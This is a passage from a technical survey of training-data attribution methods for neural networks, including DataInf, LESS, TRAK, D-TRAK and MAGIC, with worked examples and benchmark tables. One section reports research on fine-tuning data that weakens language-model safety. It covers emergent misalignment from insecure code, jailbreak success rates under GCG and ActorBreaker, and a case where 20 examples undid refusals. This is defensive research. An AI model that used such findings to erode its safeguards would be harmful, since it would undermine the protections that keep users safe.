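Vitel and Chhabra (2025) argue in *First is Not Really Better Than Last* that the standard way of combining layers is partly to blame. They point out that Li, Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores over all layers, which lets one layer with large scores outweigh the rest. Suppose three layers give one example scores of −9, 1 and 1, and another −1, −1 and −1. The first has the more negative average and so looks more helpful, although two of the three layers favor the second.

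Vitel and Chhabra tried two alternatives. The first ranks the training examples separately for each layer and validation example, then adds up the ranks. The second gives votes only to the most harmful examples according to each layer, with more votes for worse ones. Both ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong.

One study tested DataInf, the dot product and cosine similarity on RoBERTa-large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. It added noise to GLUE datasets, removed the 30% of training examples with the worst scores and retrained the models, using ten random seeds per setting. Combining scores by ranking or voting often gave better accuracy than averaging them. The middle attention layers were more informative than the first layers, which earlier research had recommended.

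These results suggest that some of DataInf's poor performance comes from how people combine its scores. They don't overturn the earlier findings, because removing noisy data is a different task from tracing a harmful answer or a backdoor. The paper's DataInf formula also leaves out the division by $\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2$. If the code leaves it out too, the experiments tested a variant of DataInf.

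### What adapter gradients leave out

Because adapter gradients don't capture the effects of pretraining data, the scores can miss much of what an answer depends on. In the harmful-data experiment, 20 examples were enough to undo the model's refusals, but the model probably learned what insider trading is during pretraining.

DataInf will always rank some fine-tuning example first, even if fine-tuning had little effect on the output. A simple check is to compare the query's loss with the adapter on and off. If the loss hardly changes, the fine-tuning data as a whole probably explains little of the output. Tracing the output to pretraining data requires the pretraining corpus and gradients for the base model's weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

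Adapter gradients also contain only part of the information in the full gradient. If $G$ is the gradient for the weight matrix $W$, then the gradients for the two adapter matrices are, apart from a constant factor,

$$\nabla_B L=GA^\top,\qquad \nabla_A L=B^\top G .$$

For example, let $A=(1,0)$, and let $G$ have the rows $(0,3)$ and $(0,2)$. Then $GA^\top$, the gradient for $B$, is zero, although $G$ is not. LoRA normally starts with $B=0$, which makes the gradient for $A$ zero as well, so a training example with this $G$ would have no effect on the first training step.

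Ignoring the rest of $G$ is correct for a model fine-tuned with LoRA, because the frozen weights don't change. But if adapter scores are used to choose data for full fine-tuning, where every weight can change, they omit part of each example's effect. Adapters also often cover only a few matrices. Kwon and colleagues attached them to the query and value matrices of Llama-2-13B-chat, as did *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) in tests that used DataInf as a baseline. Scores from those adapters don't measure how the same examples would change the other layers. If training also updates weights outside the adapter, such as a new classification layer, the scores omit the effect on those weights unless they include their gradients.

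The scores also depend on when they are computed. Early in training, $A$ is still close to its random starting values, so the gradient for $B$ partly depends on those values. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained their Llama-2-7B adapters for one epoch before using the gradients to select data.

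## Applying projected gradients to LoRA and other fine-tuning

DataInf keeps adapter gradients at full length, but other researchers shorten gradients with a random projection, as TRAK does. Many use the shortened gradients to choose data for a future model, and others use them to explain an existing model's outputs.

### LESS: choosing data for a target skill

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses a few examples of a skill to search a large fine-tuning collection for the 5% that will best teach a model that skill. The collection holds about 270,000 instructions with answers and no obvious examples of the target tasks.

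The score builds on TracIn, which takes dot products between training and query gradients at several checkpoints. Here the checkpoints would depend on the data selected, which depends on the scores. A short warm-up run avoids the circularity:

1. Train a LoRA adapter for four epochs on a random 5% of the collection and save a checkpoint after each epoch.
2. At each checkpoint, compute every candidate's adapter gradient and convert it into the step that the optimizer, Adam, would take.
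3. Project the result to 8,192 numbers with TRAK's projection code.
4. Average the projected gradients of the target examples within each subtask, such as each language in a multilingual test.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between each candidate and each subtask, weight it by the learning rate and add it up over the checkpoints. A candidate's final score is its highest over all subtasks.
6. Train a model on the top 5%.

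Adam's step for candidate $i$ is, up to the learning rate and sign,

$$\Gamma_i=\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i+\epsilon}},$$

where $m_i$ is a running average of gradients that includes the candidate's own, $v_i$ is the same for squared gradients, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The warm-up run supplies both averages. Suppose a candidate has the gradient $(3, 0.1)$, and 3 and 0.1 are also the typical sizes of the two entries. Ignoring earlier gradients in $m_i$, Adam's step is $(1,1)$. For a target example with gradient $(0,1)$, the cosine similarity rises from 0.03 to 0.71.

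Target examples keep their ordinary gradients because the score estimates how much the training step would lower their loss. The loss is averaged over the answer's tokens, which tends to give long answers small gradients, so a dot product would favor short answers. Xia and colleagues therefore use cosine similarity.

LESS keeps only the random projection from TRAK. It drops the curvature matrix, the log-odds output, the weight $1-p$ and the averaging over networks trained on random subsets. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_i+\epsilon}$, as in the first step of TrackStar, only partly replaces the curvature matrix.

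### What LESS achieved, and at what cost

Xia and colleagues tested three models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TyDiQA (questions in nine languages) and BBH (reasoning problems). Each cell gives the scores after training on a random 5% of the data, the 5% that LESS selected, and all the data.

| Model | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5 / 50.2 / 51.6 | 52.7 / 56.2 / 54.0 | 38.9 / 41.5 / 43.2 |
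| Llama-2-13B | 53.4 / 54.0 / 54.5 | 53.0 / 54.6 / 54.3 | 47.0 / 50.6 / 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 / 61.8 / 60.4 | 56.9 / 60.3 / 57.7 | 54.5 / 56.0 / 53.0 |

Training on data selected by LESS beat training on randomly selected data in all nine cases. It also beat training on the full dataset in five cases, though in one of them by only 0.3 points. Data selected with Llama-2-7B's gradients also beat randomly selected data when used to train the other two models.

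Selecting examples by the similarity of their hidden representations did worse than random selection on all three tasks, although RepSim, a similar method, had done better than gradient methods at retrieving examples of the same class. For a Bengali question about a passage, the representation-based method selected Bengali text from an unrelated task, while LESS selected an English example that also involved answering a question from a passage.

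Computing the candidates' gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU. The stored vectors take up 17.7 GB, at two bytes for each of $270{,}000\times4\times8{,}192$ numbers. Selecting data for another task then takes less than a minute.

The warm-up matters. With Llama-2-7B, selecting data with gradients from the original model gave an average score of 46.2, barely above the 46.0 of random selection, while the standard warm-up gave 49.3. The original-model version also lacked the Adam correction, so the missing warm-up may not explain the whole gap. Using one warm-up checkpoint instead of four lowered the average to 47.8.

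### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes in the wording of the target examples can change which data LESS selects. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) prepared five versions of each target set with the same content but different wording or formatting. They used each version to select 5% of the candidates and compared the selections by Jaccard similarity, the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in at least one.

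On Llama-2-7B, LESS averaged 48% over five tasks, which means two selections shared about 65% of their examples. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, it reached only 23%, or about 37% of examples shared.

Their alternative, CIGA, compares gradients in a single layer. It looks for a layer where the Adam-adjusted gradients are large but change little between versions of the same example, and chooses the one with the highest

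$$\hat\mu_l-0.7\,\hat\sigma_l .$$

Here $\hat\mu_l$ is the average gradient size in layer $l$ and $\hat\sigma_l$ is the variation between versions, both standardized across layers. The chosen layers were always near the middle of the model, between layers 12 and 16 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. CIGA then combines the gradient ranking with a ranking from a separate text-embedding model, which compares texts by meaning. The text ranking gets more weight when the gradients vary a lot with wording.

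| | LESS | TracIn | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity, Llama-2-7B | 48.2% | 49.1% | 58.3% |
| Jaccard similarity, Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0% | 35.7% | 48.7% |
| Points gained over random selection, Llama-2-7B | 0.66 | 0.43 | 2.11 |
| Points gained over random selection, Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | −0.21 | 1.04 |
| A100 hours | 74.1 | 74.1 | 21.4 |

Most of CIGA's added stability comes from choosing a single layer, since CIGA without the text ranking still reached 56.4% and 47.0%. However, CIGA was less stable than LESS on TyDiQA with Qwen3-4B-Base, at 50% compared with 63%. CIGA saves time mainly by using one checkpoint instead of four.

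Gu and colleagues also independently tested LESS on Llama-2-7B. It beat random selection by five points on TyDiQA but trailed it by 0.3 points on MMLU and 1.9 on BBH. Xia and colleagues had reported gains over random selection of 3.7 points on MMLU and 2.6 on BBH. The two studies used different candidate data, so this isn't an exact replication, but the benefit of LESS seems to depend heavily on the data and the task.

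### SimpleLoRIF: removing data that weakens safety

Gradient similarity can also help identify data to remove. Fine-tuning on harmless-looking instructions can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried to find the examples that cause this. They used SimpleLoRIF, a reduced version of LoRIF that works with gradients of the model's ordinary weights.

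SimpleLoRIF projects each layer's gradient to a 32 by 32 matrix and then applies LoRIF's rank-one approximation, so it stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. It computes gradients only for the last four transformer blocks and drops the curvature correction. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it processed all 939,343 examples in the Tulu 3 fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

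Curvature changes the order of the scores as well as their size, so Reddy and colleagues' argument that they don't need it because they only rank examples is weak. In the LoRIF experiments on GPT-2 small, leaving out curvature greatly lowered the LDS, which also depends only on order. The case for the simpler score therefore rests on the results of filtering with it.

The first test used models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect called emergent misalignment. It compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% for a Qwen model, where chance is 50%. The models had trained only on the insecure examples, so part of the difference could reflect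 familiarity with the data rather than a link between insecure code and harmful answers.

The main experiment has a stronger design. Reddy and colleagues scored each Tulu 3 example by how similar its gradient was to those of 43,469 unsafe responses. They removed the highest-scoring 20%, called the remaining data SafeTulu, and fine-tuned models on it. For comparison, they made three other datasets by removing 20% at random, using a language model's judgment of each text's safety, or using an earlier gradient method. The table gives the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of tokens to a harmful request, averaged over three training runs.

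| Model | All data | Random removal | Language-model judge | Earlier gradient method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The "up to 22%" reduction that Reddy and colleagues report is relative, from 47.7% to 37.0%. SafeTulu also lowered the success rate of ActorBreaker, an attack spread over several messages, by three to seven percentage points compared with training on all the data. Scores on general knowledge, math, coding and medicine mostly stayed close to those of the models trained on all the data.

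It is less clear why the removed examples mattered. SimpleLoRIF removed 39% of WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3 that includes refusals of harmful requests. Some of the removed examples are plain refusals, which seem unlikely to weaken safety. They may have scored highly because their topics resemble those of the unsafe responses. In a set of math problems solved with code, examples with Python error messages were overrepresented among the removals. Reddy and colleagues call such patterns suggestive but didn't test them by removing only those examples and retraining.

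### Selecting data and explaining an output

LESS estimates which examples would lower the loss on a target if a model trained on them next. Explaining an output is a different task, because it requires estimating how the output would have changed if the model's past training examples had been different. Xia and colleagues note that their measure of influence "does not permit counterfactual reasoning".

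LESS computes gradients with a model trained on a random 5% of the candidates in a warm-up run. The other 95% never influenced that model, so their scores can't explain its outputs. The model later trained on the selected data may even come from a different family. This is fine for selection, which only needs a subset that works well as a whole, but an explanation of an output has to be about the model that produced it.

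Duplicates also need different treatment when choosing training data than when explaining an existing model. LESS gives two copies of a useful example the same high score and treats their combined benefit as double, which Xia and colleagues list as a limitation. If a model trained on both copies, removing only one might change nothing. Sensitivity to wording is mostly noise when choosing data for a skill, but if a model's answer depends on the phrasing of a prompt, an explanation of that answer should reflect it.

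A selection method should beat a random selection of the same size on the target task, while a method for explaining outputs should predict how a particular output changes after retraining, which the LDS measures. SafeTulu's test falls between these two. It shows that removing about 188,000 examples as a group improved safety more than removing the same number at random, but it doesn't show which of those examples caused the difference.

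### Cheaper ensembles for TRAK

TRAK is more accurate when it averages over several networks, but training them takes a lot of compute. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces most of the networks with LoRA adapters.

They tested this on a music-generating transformer with 13 million parameters and 5,000 training examples. Without LoRA, they trained each network for 20 epochs. For the LoRA ensemble, they trained one base network on all the data for 10 epochs, then fine-tuned several rank-8 adapters for another 10 epochs, each on a different random half of the data. Each adapter, combined with the base network, counts as one network in TRAK's average.

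One base network with three adapters gave an LDS similar to that of five independent networks. Deng and colleagues plot the LDS values without listing them, so it isn't clear how much accuracy was lost, if any. Training time fell by 78.4%, scoring time by 60.5% and the number of stored parameters by 79.6%. The projected gradients would also take up less space, but the saving would be smaller because the number of sets falls only from five to three.

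The base network had been trained on every example, so an example left out of an adapter's half still influenced the result. This problem doesn't arise when the model being studied is itself a LoRA fine-tune. New adapters can then be trained from the original model on random halves of the fine-tuning data to form an ordinary TRAK ensemble, and each adapter takes little compute to train.

Deng and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Applying 25 different dropout patterns to one trained network gives 25 variants without further training. The table shows the LDS for a small classifier of handwritten digits. The middle column gives the results of repeating only TRAK's random projection, 25 times per network.

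| Networks trained | Ordinary TRAK | 25 projections, no dropout | 25 dropout patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.217 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 0.217 | 0.351 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 0.275 | 0.413 | 0.502 |

One network with 25 dropout patterns beat five independent networks. But half or more of the improvement came from repeating the projection, which suggests that the 2,048 dimensions in each projection were too few. A larger projection might give some of the same benefit without an ensemble. Dropout doesn't reduce scoring time, because every pattern needs its own gradients. A variant that uses dropout only to compute TRAK's $1-p$ factor roughly halves the scoring time with similar accuracy.

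### D-TRAK and diffusion models

A diffusion model's training loss is the squared error $\lVert\varepsilon_\theta-\varepsilon\rVert^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise added to an image and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of it. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* reports a higher LDS when TRAK's output function is the squared length of the prediction, $\lVert\varepsilon_\theta\rVert^2$, than when it is the training loss, which seems the more natural choice. Using the squared length has no theoretical justification, since it doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct. The resulting method, D-TRAK, keeps TRAK's projection and curvature matrix.

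The gradients of the two functions offer a possible explanation:

$$\nabla_\theta\lVert\varepsilon_\theta-\varepsilon\rVert^2=2(\varepsilon_\theta-\varepsilon)^\top\nabla_\theta\varepsilon_\theta,\qquad \nabla_\theta\lVert\varepsilon_\theta\rVert^2=2\,\varepsilon_\theta^\top\nabla_\theta\varepsilon_\theta .$$

The loss gradient and the D-TRAK gradient both contain $\nabla_\theta\varepsilon_\theta$, which describes how the prediction responds to the parameters. The researchers suggest that the D-TRAK gradient preserves this information better. In a well-trained model, the error $\varepsilon_\theta-\varepsilon$ is small and can point in almost any direction. Suppose the true noise is 1 for two nearly identical images, and the model predicts 0.98 for one and 1.02 for the other. The loss gradients multiply $\nabla_\theta\varepsilon_\theta$ by −0.04 and 0.04, so they point in opposite directions.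 The D-TRAK gradients multiply it by 1.96 and 2.04, so their directions remain similar.

Two other findings fit this account. When the two functions were mixed, the LDS rose as the mixture moved away from the ordinary loss in either direction. TRAK worked better at checkpoints from before the end of training, while D-TRAK worked best at the final checkpoint. Even so, the researchers say they have no satisfactory theory of why D-TRAK works better.

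They tested small diffusion models trained from scratch and Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on paintings using rank-128 LoRA (25.5 million trained parameters). To compute the LDS, they trained three models on each random subset. For attribution, they used only the final model, projecting gradients to 32,768 dimensions and averaging them over 10 or 100 noise levels. The table gives the LDS for newly generated images.

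| Training data | TRAK, 10 levels | TRAK, 100 levels | D-TRAK, 10 levels | D-TRAK, 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.058 | 0.159 | 0.188 | 0.257 |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | 0.022 | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.161 |
| Paintings in two styles, LoRA | 0.078 | 0.200 | 0.242 | 0.265 |
| Paintings in five styles, LoRA | 0.088 | 0.195 | 0.216 | 0.239 |

D-TRAK with 10 noise levels was more accurate than TRAK with 100, and it used about a tenth of the gradient computations. On the two-style paintings, TRAK came close to D-TRAK only with 1,000 noise levels and the best checkpoint.

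The researchers also removed the 1,000 highest-scoring training images for each of 60 generated images, retrained the model and generated the image again from the same random seed. For the two-style LoRA model, the median CLIP similarity between the old and new images was 0.769 using D-TRAK scores and 0.840 using TRAK scores. D-TRAK was therefore better at finding images that affected the output, although an LDS of about 0.25 still leaves most of the variation between retrained models unexplained.

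Later researchers adopted some parts of this setup and questioned others. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) also runs TRAK with only the original model, to avoid retraining. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) found that TRAK's default 16-bit numbers made results much worse on diffusion models, and recommends 32-bit. Some published comparisons may therefore understate how well the TRAK family performs.

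*Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) replaces the loss with a direct measure of how much the model's noise predictions would change if an example were removed from the training set. This avoids having to choose an output function, but a distance has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the example made the generated image more or less likely. D-TRAK remains a standard baseline. *FrED* (2026) still compares against it, using the squared length of the prediction.

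## What retraining experiments show when methods are compared

Datamodels, TRAK and DataInf all score training examples, but they estimate different effects. A datamodel describes how a training procedure behaves on average when it runs on random subsets of the data. TRAK approximates that average with a formula and a few trained networks. DataInf estimates how one particular fine-tuned model would shift if an example's weight changed slightly. The methods can therefore disagree about an example without any of them being wrong. A method also does better in a retraining experiment when the experiment makes the kind of change that the method estimates.

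### Near-duplicates under each method

In a simple example, a model has two parameters, and its output on the query is their sum. Two near-duplicate training examples, treated here as identical, both pull the first parameter toward 1. A third, unique example pulls the second parameter toward 0.4. Training minimizes half the sum of squared errors plus a small penalty, $0.05\,(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$. With $k$ of the near-duplicates in the training set, the first parameter settles at $k/(k+0.1)$, which is 0, 0.91 or 0.95 for $k = 0$, 1 or 2. The second settles at 0.36 with the unique example and at 0 without it.

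If each example enters the training set with probability one half, adding a copy raises the output by 0.91 when the other copy is absent and by 0.04 when it is present, an average of 0.48. The unique example always adds 0.36, so a datamodel ranks the copies above it. Leave-one-out ranks the unique example first, because deleting one copy from the full set lowers the output by only 0.04. The scores are on different scales, so the table gives the ratio between them.

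| Method | Score of one copy divided by score of the unique example | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Datamodel | 1.31 | the copies |
| TRAK, averaged over models trained on random subsets | 0.70 | the unique example |
| DataInf, using the model trained on all three examples | 0.69 | the unique example |
| Exact leave-one-out effect | 0.12 | the unique example |

DataInf uses only the model trained on all the data, which already fits the copies well. TRAK also uses models trained without either copy, but this barely changes the order, because half of its models were also trained without the unique example. TRAK's matrix also counts both copies in every model. A single TRAK model trained on all the data would give a ratio of 0.65. In a real network the gradients differ between models, so averaging may bring TRAK closer to a datamodel than it does here.

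The unique example matters more when deciding whether to delete one copy, but the copies matter more when identifying what content the output depends on, because removing both would lower the output by 0.95.

### What limits the linear datamodeling score

Randomness between training runs caps the LDS. Suppose a method predicts the average output for every subset perfectly. If these averages have variance $V$ across subsets, single runs on the same subset have variance $\sigma^2$, and the experimenters average $R$ runs per subset, then the correlation with the measured outputs is at most about

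$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+\sigma^2/R}} .$$

This is the ordinary correlation, but the rank correlation behaves similarly. When $V$ equals $\sigma^2$, the cap is 0.71 with one run per subset and 0.91 with five. When $V$ is a hundredth of $\sigma^2$, the cap with five runs is only 0.22, and raising it to 0.9 would take about 430 runs per subset. A low LDS can therefore come from a poor method or a noisy test.

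$V$ depends on the fraction $p$ of the data that is removed, and is proportional to $p(1-p)$ if the effects of examples add up. Removing half the data then gives about 25 times as much variance as removing 1%, so effects are easiest to measure on random halves. But the results describe models trained on half the data, where an example's near-duplicates are often missing. In the three-example case, a copy's average effect over random subsets is 11 times its effect in the full set. A good LDS on half-size subsets is therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing one example.

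The LDS is also insensitive to errors on individual examples. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) shows that when the effects of training examples are additive, the LDS for a query is roughly the correlation between the method's scores and the true effects. Doubling every score or adding a constant to all of them therefore doesn't change the LDS. With 50,000 training examples, misjudging a single one by five standard deviations would lower a perfect correlation by only about 0.00025. A method with an excellent LDS can therefore still be badly wrong about a particular document, such as one that a rights holder asks about.

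### Effects other than the average

When experimenters average over runs, the LDS tests only whether a method predicts changes in the mean output. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* points out that removing an example can also change how much the outputs vary from run to run. In a small regression task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more between retrained models. An attribution based on averages would rank the second point low despite its effect on this variation.

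The researchers propose versions of the LDS that compare other properties, such as the change in variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In preliminary tests, these versions ranked training examples differently. On handwritten digits, the researchers used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should reduce the variance, and retraining without those examples did reduce it.

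Their theory connects influence functions to unrolled differentiation, which traces how an example's weight affects the final parameters through every training step. Under certain conditions, including a learning rate that shrinks over time and convergence to a local minimum, the result approaches the ordinary influence function, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. On the concrete dataset, predictions from the two methods reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. This supports using influence functions for models trained close to convergence. A short LoRA fine-tune may stop well before convergence, which makes methods that follow the actual training steps attractive.

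### MAGIC: differentiating through a training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes the randomness in training instead of averaging over it. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so training on the same examples always gives the same model. The task, which Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model attribution, is to predict what this specific model would have output if some of its training examples had been missing. A perfect prediction is possible in principle because only the data varies.

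MAGIC multiplies each training example's loss by a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent. The trained model's output is then a function $f(w)$ of these weights, and MAGIC computes the exact derivative of $f$ with respect to each one. This gives the influence function of the actual training run without a curvature matrix, damping or the assumption that training reached a minimum. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, MAGIC adds up their derivatives, as the other methods add up their scores.

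Let $s_t$ be the state of training after $t$ steps, which includes the parameters and any running averages that the optimizer keeps. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_w f=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial w},$$

where the last factor covers only the direct effect of the weights on step $t$. MAGIC evaluates the sum backward from the final step.

A two-step run shows how this works. The model's only parameter starts at 0 and is also its output. The learning rate is 0.5. The first step uses example A, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, and moves the parameter to 0.5. The second uses example B, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, and moves it to 1.75.

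1. Start at the end. Example B's weight affects the output directly, by 1.25, the length of the second step.
2. Go back one step. If the parameter had been slightly higher before the second step, only half of the difference would have survived, because the second step moves the parameter halfway to 3 from wherever it is.
3. Example A's weight changes the parameter by 0.5 in the first step. Half of that survives, so its influence on the output is 0.25.

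Retraining without A gives 1.5, and retraining without B gives 0.5, so both predictions are exact. Retraining without either gives 0, a drop of 1.75, but the two influences add up to only 1.5. Even an exact derivative leaves out the interaction between examples, and the error tends to grow as more data is removed. A step-by-step method like TracIn would give A an influence of 0.5, because it doesn't account for how later steps weaken the effect of an early one.

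The REPLAY algorithm makes the calculation practical for real networks. Keeping every intermediate state of a run with $T$ steps would take too much memory, so REPLAY keeps on the order of $\log T$ states at a time and recomputes the others as needed.

### Why the run must be deterministic and smooth

If the run weren't deterministic, retraining would change the output for reasons unrelated to the data, and no derivative could predict that part of the change. Smoothness matters because MAGIC estimates the effect of removing an example completely by extrapolating linearly from a tiny change in its weight. Doubling a small change in the weight should roughly double the change in the output. In a run that isn't smooth, the derivative varies wildly with the weights, so its value at one point is little help in predicting the output for nearby training sets.

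Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. The Adam optimizer, for instance, divides by the square root of a running average $v$ of squared gradients. The slope of $\sqrt v$ is $1/(2\sqrt v)$, which is 500,000 at $v=10^{-12}$. Adding $10^{-6}$ inside the square root, as Ilyas and Engstrom did for their largest model, lowers the slope to 500. They also found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training can be enough to make the rest of training smooth. MAGIC then analyzes only the later steps, so it can't attribute anything to the data used in the first ones. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also finds that the validity of such attributions depends on the training recipe.

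MAGIC therefore suits people who control the training. Someone who downloads a model can't use MAGIC to explain it unless they can repeat the original training run with the same data in the same order.

### How much accuracy TRAK gives up

Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and EK-FAC by removing random parts of the training data and retraining with everything else fixed. The table gives the LDS for removing 1%.

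| Model and training data | Queries | MAGIC | TRAK and EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 | 50 test images | 0.96 | about 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B fine-tuned with LoRA on about 270,000 instructions | 32 MMLU questions | 0.97 | no better than chance |

In a third test, with GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, MAGIC's LDS was again close to 1 when little training data was removed. The other two methods scored below 0.4 in all three tests. Their predicted changes in loss were also of the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them beside the actual changes. The LDS does not measure such errors of scale, but they matter to anyone who wants to know how large an effect is.

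Like TRAK, MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up one score per example. Because MAGIC's predictions are nearly perfect when 1% of the data is removed, additivity can't explain TRAK's lower accuracy in that setting. TRAK's errors come either from its approximations, such as treating the network as linear around its final parameters, or from estimating a different quantity.

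That second possibility makes it hard to treat the gap as a measure of TRAK's error. TRAK averages over several networks to predict how a new model would respond, while this test concerns one fixed run. Part of that run's response to missing data is specific to its starting weights and data order, and even a perfect prediction of the average response would miss that part. If that part made up half of the variance, a perfect prediction of the average would score 0.71. It would have to make up 94% of the variance to explain a score of 0.25 by itself. TRAK's approximations seem likely to account for much of the gap, but Ilyas and Engstrom don't separate the two causes. They do note that averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds would accurately predict the average response, which would allow a fairer comparison.

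MAGIC's advantage also depends on removing only a small part of the data, and its LDS falls as the fraction removed grows toward 20%. Chen and colleagues measured MAGIC's LDS again with 300 retrained models for each fraction. For ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten different seeds, the average LDS was 0.909 with 1% of the data removed and 0.778 with 5% removed. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple children's stories, it was above 0.99 at both fractions. Fine-tuning may be easier to predict because the parameters move less, although the two experiments also differ in their data, models and optimizers. Neither study tests removing a random half of the data, the setting where datamodels perform best.

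### The cost per query

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through the whole training run for each query, which in practice takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, this takes about 15 minutes on an A100. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long for a single query (5 to 25 hours) because they first process every training example, but further queries then take little compute. MAGIC uses the least compute of the three up to somewhere between 20 and 100 queries, but scoring all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with it would take about 2,500 GPU-hours.

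Chen and colleagues reduce this computation by combining queries. The derivative of a weighted sum of outputs is the same weighted sum of their derivatives, so one backward pass can measure the influences on any mixture of queries. They measure a limited number of mixtures, then estimate each query's influences as closely as those measurements allow. Each backward pass requires an additional forward pass of derivatives through training.

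MAGE and SPELL are two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE is designed to reconstruct the full table of influences with the smallest total squared error, and SPELL is designed to produce a high LDS. The table shows results for 500 queries after removing 1% of the data. The relative error is the size of the error divided by the size of the true table of influences.

| Method | Backward passes | Relative error, CIFAR-10 | LDS, CIFAR-10 | LDS, language model |
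|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.785 | 0.454 | 0.545 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.161 | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Measuring the first 100 queries individually | 100 | 0.854 | 0.341 | 0.412 |

SPELL keeps about half of MAGIC's LDS with a fifth of the backward passes. Comparing SPELL with MAGE gives another reason not to rely on the LDS alone. MAGE reproduces the influences far more accurately overall but has a lower LDS than SPELL, because the total error depends mostly on the queries with the largest influences, while the LDS counts every query equally.

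### SOURCE, ASTRA and a 2026 comparison

SOURCE (2024) also tracks an example's effect through later training updates, but it approximates the calculation instead of differentiating every step exactly. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* introduces ASTRA, which keeps the ordinary influence function and improves the estimate of the inverse Hessian-vector product. Li and colleagues describe ASTRA as using EK-FAC to make the series that LiSSA sums converge faster.

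ASTRA divides its step in each direction by EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature there, so the steepest direction no longer limits the step size for all the others. If every true curvature were within 20% of its estimate, each step would leave at most 20% of the previous error, and three steps would reduce the error to below 1% of its initial size. ASTRA can therefore correct EK-FAC's errors in a few steps, but the result still describes a small change near the final model, not the path that training took.

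*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The software library it presents follows dattri (2024), a more general library by several of the same researchers. The earlier library can run projected-gradient methods on a single GPU for models with billions of parameters. The comparison includes MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC, TrackStar and AdamW-influence, which follows training as SOURCE does but also accounts for the optimizer's running averages and weight decay. Three of the dattri-LLM library's developers also worked on AdamW-influence.

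Researchers trained GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B for one pass over 512 short passages. They then removed one of 50 randomly chosen passages at a time, repeated the run with the same randomness and measured the loss on 64 other passages, which served as queries. For each query, they calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and the 50 measured changes in loss. On GPT-2, the average correlation was 0.845 for AdamW-influence with full gradients and 0.833 for MAGIC, and AdamW-influence took less time.

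Fixing the randomness thus makes leave-one-out effects measurable without thousands of repeated runs. The correlations are still below 1, probably because removing an example is not an infinitesimal change and the effects are small enough for rounding errors to matter. The run was only 16 steps long, so the result may not hold for longer training, where each effect passes through many more updates.

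Reducing the gradients lowered the accuracy of AdamW-influence. Averaging ten random selections of 8,192 gradient entries per layer gave higher correlations than averaging ten selections of 512 on all three models, but took two to three times as long. This agrees with the earlier finding that larger projections improve the LDS of LoGRA and LoRIF. The experiment didn't include TRAK or DataInf.

### No direct ranking of TRAK and DataInf

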